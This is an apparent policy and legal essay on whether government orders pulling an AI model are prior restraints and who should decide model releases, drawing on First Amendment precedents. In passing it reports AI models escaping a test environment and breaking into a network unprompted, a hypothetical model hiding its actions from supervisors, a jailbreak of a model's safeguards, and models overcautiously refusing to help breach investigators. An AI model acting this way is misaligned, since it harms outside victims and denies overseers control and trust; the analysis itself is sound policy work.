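The government won a case of this kind in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, by his account using only unclassified sources. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article as an argument against official secrecy. An editor sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

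In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked a magazine from publishing the technical passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical and because this time the government had a specific statute. He also weighed the "disparity of risk" between wrongly silencing the magazine, which would damage press freedom, and wrongly letting it publish, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

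This reasoning would let the government win any case by describing a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely. It also accepts a claim that an article could speed up a weapons programme, whereas Stewart required that disclosure would "surely" cause harm.

The magazine soon found that two government reports containing the same three key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still kept the injunction, because officials had declassified the reports by mistake and withdrew them once they noticed. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, seven newspapers printed a letter in which physicists at government laboratories listed published sources for the secret, and another paper printed a private citizen's account of it. The government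 dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article ran in November. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it is a weak precedent. Even so, officials in 1979 did more than the Commerce Department did in June 2026. They told the magazine what they objected to and persuaded a judge before any restraint took effect.

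### Encryption code under the export rules

The encryption cases are closer to the June order because they concerned the same export regulations. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department agency now called BIS, which kept the licence requirement.

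In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code does, but the majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function.

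They then applied *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, which sets three conditions for a licensing system that covers speech:

- The restraint lasts only for a short, fixed period.
- A court can review it quickly.
- The censor has to go to court and prove its case.

The encryption rules failed at least the first two. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The majority did not have to decide how dangerous Snuffle was, because the government never claimed that publishing it would cause immediate harm.

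The holding was narrow. The majority said much software is not expressive, and took no position on object code, the form that a computer runs. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought source code is mainly a tool, since most people who obtain an encryption program want to use it and very few want to read it.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 with a ruling that Bernstein lacked standing (Brausch 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). People who say "code is speech" often overlook this history. For example, the Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* bases its argument against the June order on *Bernstein* as if it were still good law.

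A similar ruling survives. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will reduce them. The court sent the case back without applying this test because the encryption rules had just changed.

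### Gun files

Defense Distributed, a company that publishes designs for home-made guns, put files for a plastic pistol online in 2013. The State Department ordered it to take them down under the arms export rules, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The company sued in 2015. A federal appeals court declined to suspend the controls during the case, without deciding whether the files were speech. The first Trump administration settled in 2018 by agreeing to allow publication, but several states sued to block it.

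The federal government later moved the gun files to the Commerce Department's export regulations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally exempts published software, but it still requires a licence to post gun files online if they are ready to load into a 3D printer. BIS therefore already has a publicly adopted rule that treats putting a working file on the internet as an export.

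New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company in July 2018, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes.

On 12 February, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not given enough facts to show that its code was expressive. Knapp's *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reports that the court refused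 a rehearing in April. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer claiming that its model is speech would have to say who expresses what to whom.

### TikTok

The government's most useful precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided without dissent on 17 January 2025. The Court upheld a 2024 law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but did not treat it as a prior restraint. They asked only whether it served an important interest unrelated to what people said on the app, and did not burden far more speech than necessary. They held that keeping the data of 170 million American users from the Chinese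 government justified the law.

Lutnick could describe the June order in similar terms, since his letter was about who might use the models, not any opinion they might express. But Congress had passed a specific law against TikTok, ByteDance had about nine months to comply, and a sale would have let the app continue. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow. TikTok went offline for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent took over the American business, and Americans kept using the app.

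### The case against an order, premise by premise

The argument that an order against a model is a prior restraint has three premises: the code or the output is speech, the government restricts it because of what it communicates, and the danger is not certain enough to justify the restriction. Whether these premises hold depends on whether the order covers publishing the model's weights, reading its answers on a hosted service, or letting it work as an agent that takes actions such as running programs and logging in to other computers.

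| Premise | Published weights | A hosted model's answers | A model acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is speech | Doubtful | Probably, for most answers | Messages, yes; break-ins, no |
| The order targets what it communicates | Usually not | Depends on the order | Rarely |
| The danger is too uncertain | Often, but nobody can undo a release | Usually | Not always |

#### Whether it is speech

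Weights are the hardest of the three to call speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people write source code partly for one another to read, while even an expert cannot read a model's weights. It quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's reply to *Junger*. Kerr argued that handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this does not make the padlock speech, because every object would be speech if conveying information about itself were enough.

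Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that a language model's weights are a record of human speech that people selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. He adds that it should not matter that nobody can read the weights, since nobody can read the grooves of a CD either.

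Paradis is right about the CD, so unreadability can't settle the question. But a CD plays back a song that somebody recorded, while a set of weights contains no particular message until a user asks for one. His argument applies better to a rule about training, such as a ban on using certain political texts, than to a rule against exporting the file. A court that followed the Third Circuit would probably want evidence that researchers use the weights to exchange ideas. Some researchers do study them for that purpose, but most people download a model to run it.

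A hosted model's answers look much more like speech, because they are mostly words that a person reads. In the California case over the Pentagon's designation, the *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), from a group of free-speech organisations, argues that Claude's answers and refusals express choices Anthropic made in training it. The brief relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as expression. Anthropic's published principles for Claude support the brief's argument.

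Anthropic does not know what Claude will say, and it may not want to claim an answer that defames somebody as its own. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether a company is still expressing itself once it leaves the decisions to AI. Claude's refusals are easier to attribute to Anthropic than its answers, because the company decided in advance what Claude should refuse.

Whether an AI agent's output is speech depends on what the agent does. An email it writes for its user is speech. If it finds a flaw in a hospital's server and uses it to get in, the commands it sends are text, but they don't express an idea, just as a burglar doesn't express one by typing a stolen door code.

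#### Whether the order targets what it communicates

Rules about weights usually concern what a model can do, so after *Junger* a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in the TikTok case. In 2001 another appeals court took roughly this approach to a program for breaking DVD copy protection. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

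An order could target the content of hosted answers, for example by forbidding a model to explain how to exploit a particular flaw. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick's letter instead covered whole models. That makes it harder to argue that he objected to a particular message. It also means that he blocked a lot of unrelated speech, such as recipes, essays and legal advice, because of a worry about hacking.

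The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, also notes that the government put export controls on Anthropic's models but left other models with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary system. This uneven treatment makes the controls harder to defend as a neutral measure based on capabilities, whether or not officials meant to retaliate.

With agents, the government can avoid the prior restraint problem by forbidding specific acts. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether a person or a program does it, and few people would call that law censorship.

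#### Whether the danger is certain enough

On the public evidence, the June order would fail both Brennan's and Stewart's tests, because Anthropic says weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. A judge who reasoned like Warren might still side with the government, because a hacking tool in the wrong hands could do enormous harm. But even that judge would want to know whether Fable 5 made such harm more likely.

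The government can usually wait for evidence about a hosted model before acting, because the host can still withdraw it. To prevent harm from published weights, it would have to act before publication, because no one can withdraw them afterward. Any harm they cause is therefore irreparable, though that does not make it immediate or certain.

The challenger's case against a restraint is weakest for AI agents. A country that read Morland's article would still have needed factories, scientists and years of work to use it. An agent that can find and exploit a flaw can do harm without anyone acting on what it writes. The break-ins that three developers disclosed over the summer show that this danger is more than conjecture. It is a stronger reason to limit what an agent may connect to than to shut off a chatbot.

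#### A challenge based on procedure

A challenger might be able to skip the arguments about content and danger, because the judges in *Bernstein*, including the dissenter, agreed that the government's purpose is irrelevant when a licensing system gives officials too much discretion over speech. By that standard the June letter was worse than the encryption rules, since it had no end date, was largely exempt from court review, and would have left Anthropic to start any lawsuit itself.

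This is probably the best free-speech argument against the order, but it depends on showing that access to a model is closely tied to expression. Because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, a court could easily decide that the letter regulated a commercial service.

### A product or a service

The government's simplest answer is that a running model is something people use, like a car or a telephone line, and that the state may order dangerous products off the market. In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a product-liability case proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a teenage user. She said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

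The First Amendment can still protect a product, though. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. Conway allowed product claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, an order to repair a faulty age check is easier to defend than an order to remove a model.

The government would also have trouble defending the June order consistently under both export law and the First Amendment. Under export law, it would argue that users receive controlled technology. Under the First Amendment, it would prefer to argue that they receive a cloud service. But BIS has long left cloud services outside its regulations, so the more successful that argument was, the more it would weaken the government's claim that anything was exported.

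### The user's right to receive answers

A model's users have constitutional rights, though the model itself has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The senders were foreign governments and publishers, so the Court based its decision on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material. A user of Fable 5 could make a similar argument without proving that Claude, or even Anthropic, was speaking.

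Even some people who do not think weights are speech find this theory persuasive. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. Conway also let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech. For hosted models, this theory is the more promising route because it doesn't require a court to decide who wrote an answer.

The right to receive information has limits. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, so the French user in Paris could not rely on it, though the Canadian engineer in San Francisco could. The government would say that it never barred Americans. The right is also strongest when the government cuts off the only source, and everybody could still put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's model.

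### What the older cases suggest for open weights

Restraints on technical information have tended to last only while few people had it. In the Morland, pistol and encryption cases, the number of copies already in circulation mattered more than the publisher's legal position. The order against Morland's article ended when newspapers printed the same facts, and the order against the pistol files came after they had been downloaded 100,000 times. The encryption rules lasted longer, but the government loosened them before a higher court gave a final ruling.

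Weights are easier to keep secret than a bomb design in one respect, because nobody can work out Claude's weights by reading and asking questions, as Morland did with the principle of the hydrogen bomb. An export control can work as long as the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Once they are published, the control becomes hard to enforce, as it was for the pistol files. BIS seems to have accepted this when it left published weights out of the AI Diffusion Rule. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes its reason, that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks".

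The government has even less control over models from abroad. Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which calls a ban a terrible idea but recommends including open models in risk reviews. An American who challenged a ban on downloading the Chinese models could cite *Lamont*, since the complaint would again be that the government was keeping foreign material from people who had asked for it.

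To stop an American developer from publishing weights, the government has to act before they are released, when the evidence of harm is likely to be weakest. An order at that stage is also the hardest to defend under the First Amendment if courts treat weights as speech. If courts instead follow Rozenshtein and treat weights as machinery, Congress could require a licence to publish the most dangerous models, much as BIS already does for files used to print guns.

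## The arguments over who should have the last word

Even if the courts settled every legal doubt about the June order, people would still disagree about who should decide when a model is too dangerous to sell. Few want the government or the developers to decide alone. Amodei, whose company fought the Pentagon over its terms of use, thinks the government should be able to block a model. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls heavy-handed pre-approval "deeply flawed" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* but still wants Congress to write rules for the process. The disagreement is mostly about what officials should have to show before they act and who should check them.

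### The case for public authority

The argument for giving the government the last word has four premises:

1. A dangerous model can harm people who never agreed to use it.
2. Developers make money by releasing models, so they tend to underrate the danger.
3. The government knows things about attackers that developers do not.
4. In a democracy, decisions about public danger belong to people who answer to voters.

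A customer who dislikes a developer's terms can buy something else, but a model can also harm people who never agreed to those terms, such as a hospital that loses its records to a hacker using the model. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office published in August, five senators gave a real example from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to.

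That break-in supports the premise about harm, but not a veto over release, because it happened during an internal test. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. In comments that the advocacy group Encode reproduces, she warns that barriers to release would lengthen the time that only the company has the model. She would rather have each company's most capable models assessed every few months, whether or not they are on sale. The harm to outsiders is therefore a reason for public authority over what developers do with dangerous models, of which release is only one part.

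Toner does accept the premise about profit, describing "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for government authority over AI, told Axios that a sport's referee has to be separate from its players.

Developers can answer that they sometimes hold models back voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Officials have bad incentives too, because people will blame them for letting through a model that criminals then use, but hardly anyone will notice if they delay a useful model for a month. Voluntary restraint is a fair defence of a careful company, but it does not protect the public from careless ones. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A public rule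 can bind every developer, whereas one developer's caution does not bind its competitors and may send its customers to them.

OpenAI concedes that the government has better information about threats. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law published on 2 June, lists classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence among the things no company can replicate. In the Fable 5 case, however, officials seem to have acted on information from a company, since Amazon found the jailbreak and told the White House. Officials may also have had intelligence about foreign spies, which would fit the wording of Lutnick's letter, but they have not said so publicly. A government that knows about a threat can often just tell the developer, so its knowledge is a reason to let it decide mainly when it cannot share what it knows.

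The premise about democracy is the hardest to dispute in principle. OpenAI writes that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. Thayer argues that those most accountable to the American people should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". But a private letter from a cabinet secretary is only weakly democratic. Congress had passed no standard for withdrawing a model, and officials did not publish one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics. Voters can remove a president, but they cannot judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The premise is therefore a better argument for letting Congress decide than for leaving the decision to the Commerce Secretary.

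### The case for the developer

Developers know their models best. Anthropic trained Fable 5, built its safeguards and had watched outsiders attack them for thousands of hours. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts the point, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He adds that Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own voluntary rules. When a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, he writes, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its list much more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

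However, developers do not know their models as well as this argument requires. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and OpenAI presumably did not expect its models to leave the test environment. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues against government approval on the grounds that if developers with full access cannot predict how a model will fail, a certificate from officials would give "a false sense of security". That may be so, but a developer's own assurance has the same weakness. The sensible response is to have more than one group test a model.

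Developers also fear that officials will act from favour or spite, and they had plenty of reasons to in 2026. Judge Lin found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's separate order excluding Anthropic, and the majority found that the company's advocacy had not caused that exclusion. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the June export order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to exclude Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions. Weeks later, Anthropic got its models back after promising the government early access to future ones.

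Companies have favourites too. Anthropic chose which firms could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software, and the firms it left out could not appeal. Denying the government a formal veto would do little to prevent spite, because officials acted without one, using an export statute and purchasing laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Londoño dislikes the drug approval system but thinks the informal system for AI is worse, because the Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds and explain its decisions. Standards and appeals probably matter more for preventing spite than whether the power to block exists.

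Another argument is that a veto slows down the people who defend computer systems. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the team behind Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. By late May, Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and the projects had patched 97 of them. Krikorian points out that defenders lack people to sort and repair the flaws. A model can help with repairs too, but a pause of a few weeks in finding new flaws matters less when about 1,500 known ones are still unpatched.

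Krikorian also doubts that the shutdown denied attackers much. In a simulated cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that Anthropic had no large lead. Krikorian grants that an export control can gain time and that this has some value.

The senators worry that customers who cannot rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones. They note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though this shows what investors expected rather than what customers did. Their more concrete example is the company that OpenAI's models broke into, which had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. Developers had trained those American models and set their safeguards, so developers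 also hindered defenders. The senators suggest that unpredictable officials may be making developers overcautious.

How burdensome a review would be depends on how long it takes. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, whereas developers often build models in months. OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6. An agency that had to give written reasons and hear appeals would probably take longer, but it need not take nearly as long as the FAA.

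Finally, developers can appeal to property and free speech. Anthropic paid to build its models, and companies in a free country do not normally need permission to sell a product. But owning a dangerous product has never included an unlimited right to sell it, and Amodei compares models to cars, aircraft and drugs. Free speech protects a model's answers better than its ability to break into computers. Both rights are much stronger arguments against forcing a company to run a model than against making it stop.

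### A power to block, with conditions

Amodei published his essay on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 went on sale and two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He proposed requiring developers to let a qualified third party test models above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then "block or deter" a model if the tests indicated that it posed unacceptable risks. Officials could not use the power for anything else, and there would be protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

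The essay leaves open what those protections would be. Anthropic (2026) listed some options in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which came out alongside it. The rules would cover a developer that uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one option, a government agency could act in four situations:

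- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for these penalties, hold equally capable models to the same standard, and give developers a fast appeal. Congress could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might get a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

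With all these limits in place, Commerce could not have withdrawn Fable 5 based on Amazon's report. It would have needed an outside evaluator, or Anthropic itself, to find a risk of catastrophe, and according to Anthropic, even the government's own testers thought the safeguards were extremely strong. The limits would have spared millions of users an apparently needless shutdown. But if officials learned of a real danger after the evaluation, they would have to wait for an evaluator to reassess the model.

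OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would give the government less power. Developers would have to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate their most capable models before public release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI, a civilian body, would run the evaluations with people and classified data from other agencies. It could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. It could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

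In her critique of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, accepts that there is a legitimate reason to avoid a single government censor, and thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits would work well enough for most risks. But neither can undo a catastrophe, and under the deadline rule a model can go on sale because the evaluator was too busy. She suggests giving the evaluator a limited extension instead.

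OpenAI could argue that its plan respects democratic authority, since Congress would set the rules and companies would make decisions within them, as in most industries. But a company that disagreed with CAISI about a catastrophic risk would still have the last word.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third body in July. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry pays for and the federal government supervises. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The reviews could later become a condition for selling a model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

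Rozenshtein, writing three days after the June letter, was less concerned with which body does the work. He argued that Congress has to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington means to treat models as national-security assets that it can switch on and off. He did not propose the standards himself. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds a practical reason to involve Congress, since a statute would also bind the next administration.

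| Proposal | Who tests the model | Could the government stop a release? | Main protection for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators, and perhaps later a government agency | Yes, in some versions | Limited grounds, courts and a fast appeal |
| OpenAI | CAISI | No | The developer decides, and may release if CAISI is late |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | Possibly later, through rules on market access | Review is voluntary at first |
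| Rozenshtein | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | Standards and a process set by statute |

#### What the companies stand to gain

Each developer has proposed a plan that suits its own interests. OpenAI's would leave release decisions with companies, and Hassabis's would have the industry pay for the body that oversees it. Anthropic was selling a model that outside testers had already examined at length, so it could expect to do well under a system based on outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that all three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups do not.

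David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry ends up controlling the rules that are supposed to restrain it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's plan to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that cheap copies never reach the market.

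Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds weaken that comparison, because a small start-up would be exempt from the rules until it had grown very large. Khan identifies a less obvious route to regulatory capture in OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI would work out how to measure AI's ability to improve itself together with the companies it is measuring, and would rely partly on their data. Whoever defines that test largely decides which models count as dangerous, whatever the statute says. She suggests that CAISI should publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over the wording.

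A company's interest in a proposal is a reason to read it carefully but not to reject it. Amodei asked for a power that the government could use against his own product, which deserves some credit. But the version he requested would have stopped the government from using that power as it did two days later.

#### Those who want no licence at all

Some critics think no set of conditions would make a licensing power safe. The Center for Data Innovation predicts delay and political interference, and notes that even the government's review of books by former security officials has led to years of disputes. It could add that someone must apply even excellent statutory standards, and that a president can appoint a loyalist to do it.

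This argument has been harder to make since June. It compares licensing with a free market, but officials can now stop a model without any licensing law. *Check Before Launch*, by Third Way, a centre-left think tank that favours mandatory vetting, says a standing government veto is "already the status quo". Several of the sceptics now take a similar view. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article opposing licensing in the newsletter Out of Control, says the unexplained use of export controls is far worse than licensing and argues for a statute that civilians would administer.

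The sceptics would need Congress to take existing powers away from the President, and not create new ones, to get the free market they prefer. Congress might do that, but it would still have to decide what officials may do in a real emergency. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies for security problems. A law that offered some, such as suspending one risky feature or limiting access to vetted users, might satisfy more of the sceptics than a simple power to approve or refuse.

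### When the evidence is secret

Suppose an intelligence agency learns from a spy that a hostile government has found a universal jailbreak for a commercially available model. The agency wants the model offline tonight, but telling the developer how it knows could get the spy killed.

The case for public authority is strongest when the government knows something the developer cannot. A developer with the last word might reasonably refuse to act, because it could not tell a true warning from a pretext. It would hear only that officials have a serious concern they cannot explain, which is roughly what Anthropic says it heard in June.

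Both companies' proposals handle this badly. Under OpenAI's, CAISI could tell the developer to withdraw the model but could not force it to. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's, the agency could not act on its own assessment and would need an evaluator to receive the intelligence and confirm the danger. Khan doubts that even CAISI could easily get such intelligence now, because the necessary clearances and channels between agencies do not exist in usable form. Third Way would require evaluators to consult the intelligence agencies, which would help before a release but not on the night in question.

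A workable rule would treat pausing a model and keeping it offline as separate decisions. Officials could order a pause of a few days based on secret evidence. To extend it, they would have to persuade someone independent who can read the evidence, such as a judge or an evaluator with a security clearance. American judges already read classified evidence in private in some national-security cases. Officials would give the developer as much of their reasoning as they can safely disclose, and a chance to answer it. The five senators asked the administration about most of these points in August, including notice, rebuttal, appeal and the standards for emergencies.

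Officials may not need to withhold all the evidence from the developer. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and OpenAI has cleared staff who work with the government. Officials could often show the evidence to one or two cleared employees, who could at least say whether the jailbreak works. The developer often needs to know only what the attackers can do, not how the agency found out.

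This rule would make a pretext harder to sustain, since officials would have to put their reasons in writing within days and defend them to someone outside the administration. Some pretexts would still succeed, because a judge who hears only the government's side will probably defer to it most of the time.

### When the government wants a withdrawn model back

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model sometimes hides what it is doing from the people who supervise it, and withdraws the model from every customer. The military depends on the model, and the government orders the company to restore it for official use only.

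Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) a week before the Fable 5 shutdown. It requires national-security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly violates the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

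The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls ending a contract the "backstop" for the ban on kill switches, but this is an odd punishment for a company that has already decided to stop supplying the product. It might deter a company that wants to keep its other government business, but it would not bring the model back. The words "other means" could cover something stronger, such as the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February.

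The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to settle the question of who has the last word by contract. Its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from March, would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a model for any lawful purpose until the contract ended. The draft would have barred the model from refusing tasks on the basis of the supplier's own policies, but would not have required the supplier to retrain it. After companies objected, the agency proposed a narrower clause that limits the licence to the work described in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

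#### Why a power to stop is not a power to compel

The arguments for letting the government stop a developer from releasing a model mostly don't support letting it compel a developer to offer a model it has withdrawn, even though both are decisions about release. Applying the four premises to a withdrawn model shows why.

People outside the contract are still at risk, which is now a reason to leave the model off. Limiting it to official use would not necessarily protect them, since a model that deceives its supervisors could do damage from inside a government network. The suspicion about profit is also much weaker, because the developer is giving up revenue, though it may have another bad motive, such as wanting better terms from the Pentagon. One test is whether it has withdrawn the model from everyone. If it tells the military that the model is unsafe while still selling it to banks, officials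 have good reason to doubt the explanation.

The government's secret knowledge still counts, because officials may know that an attack is coming and that analysts will miss it without the model. Officials also have democratic authority to decide how the country defends itself and to accept risks in doing so. But their authority over soldiers does not automatically extend to a company's engineers. Similarly, the FAA's power to ground an aircraft does not let it order an airline to fly one that the airline believes is unsafe.

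The developer's claims of property and conscience have the most weight against an order to restore a hosted model. Such an order requires people to run the servers, watch for failures and repair what breaks, while an order to stop only requires the developer to refrain from acting. If the restored model then hurts somebody, the company will have helped to cause a harm that it tried to prevent.

If the government can block a model but not compel its use, the model runs only when the developer and the government both agree. If the government can also compel its use, it can have the model run even if the developer refuses. That would be a much larger power, and arguing for the power to block does not justify it.

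#### What the government can fairly ask for

The best objection is that a sudden withdrawal can kill people too. An army that loses a tool in the middle of an operation is in danger, and Thayer is right that a supplier should not expect to become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. Krikorian sees merit in the principle against sudden withdrawal, and points out that the government broke it in June when, in one evening and on verbal evidence, officials switched off a system that millions of civilians relied on.

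However, the government can protect itself without forcing anyone to restore a model. It can buy from several suppliers, and it can insist on a notice period and a handover, which Amodei offered in February. It can also hold its own copy. Anthropic cannot switch off the versions of Claude Gov that the Pentagon already has, so if the company declared one of them unsafe, the military could keep running it as far as its contract allows. The developer would have a duty to explain the danger clearly, and officials would then be taking the risk themselves rather than making the developer take it.

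Compulsion may still be right in some emergencies, for instance if a war has begun and no other model will do. Governments have compelled companies to supply goods in wartime before. But officials would need to justify such an order separately, by showing that nothing else would work and that the danger of going without the model exceeds the danger the developer found. At the least, Congress should have to authorise the order in advance, limit how long it lasts and make the government pay for any harm the model does. An order to retrain the model, or to remove the safeguard that led the developer to notice the problem, would need an even stronger justification.

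### When the weights are already public

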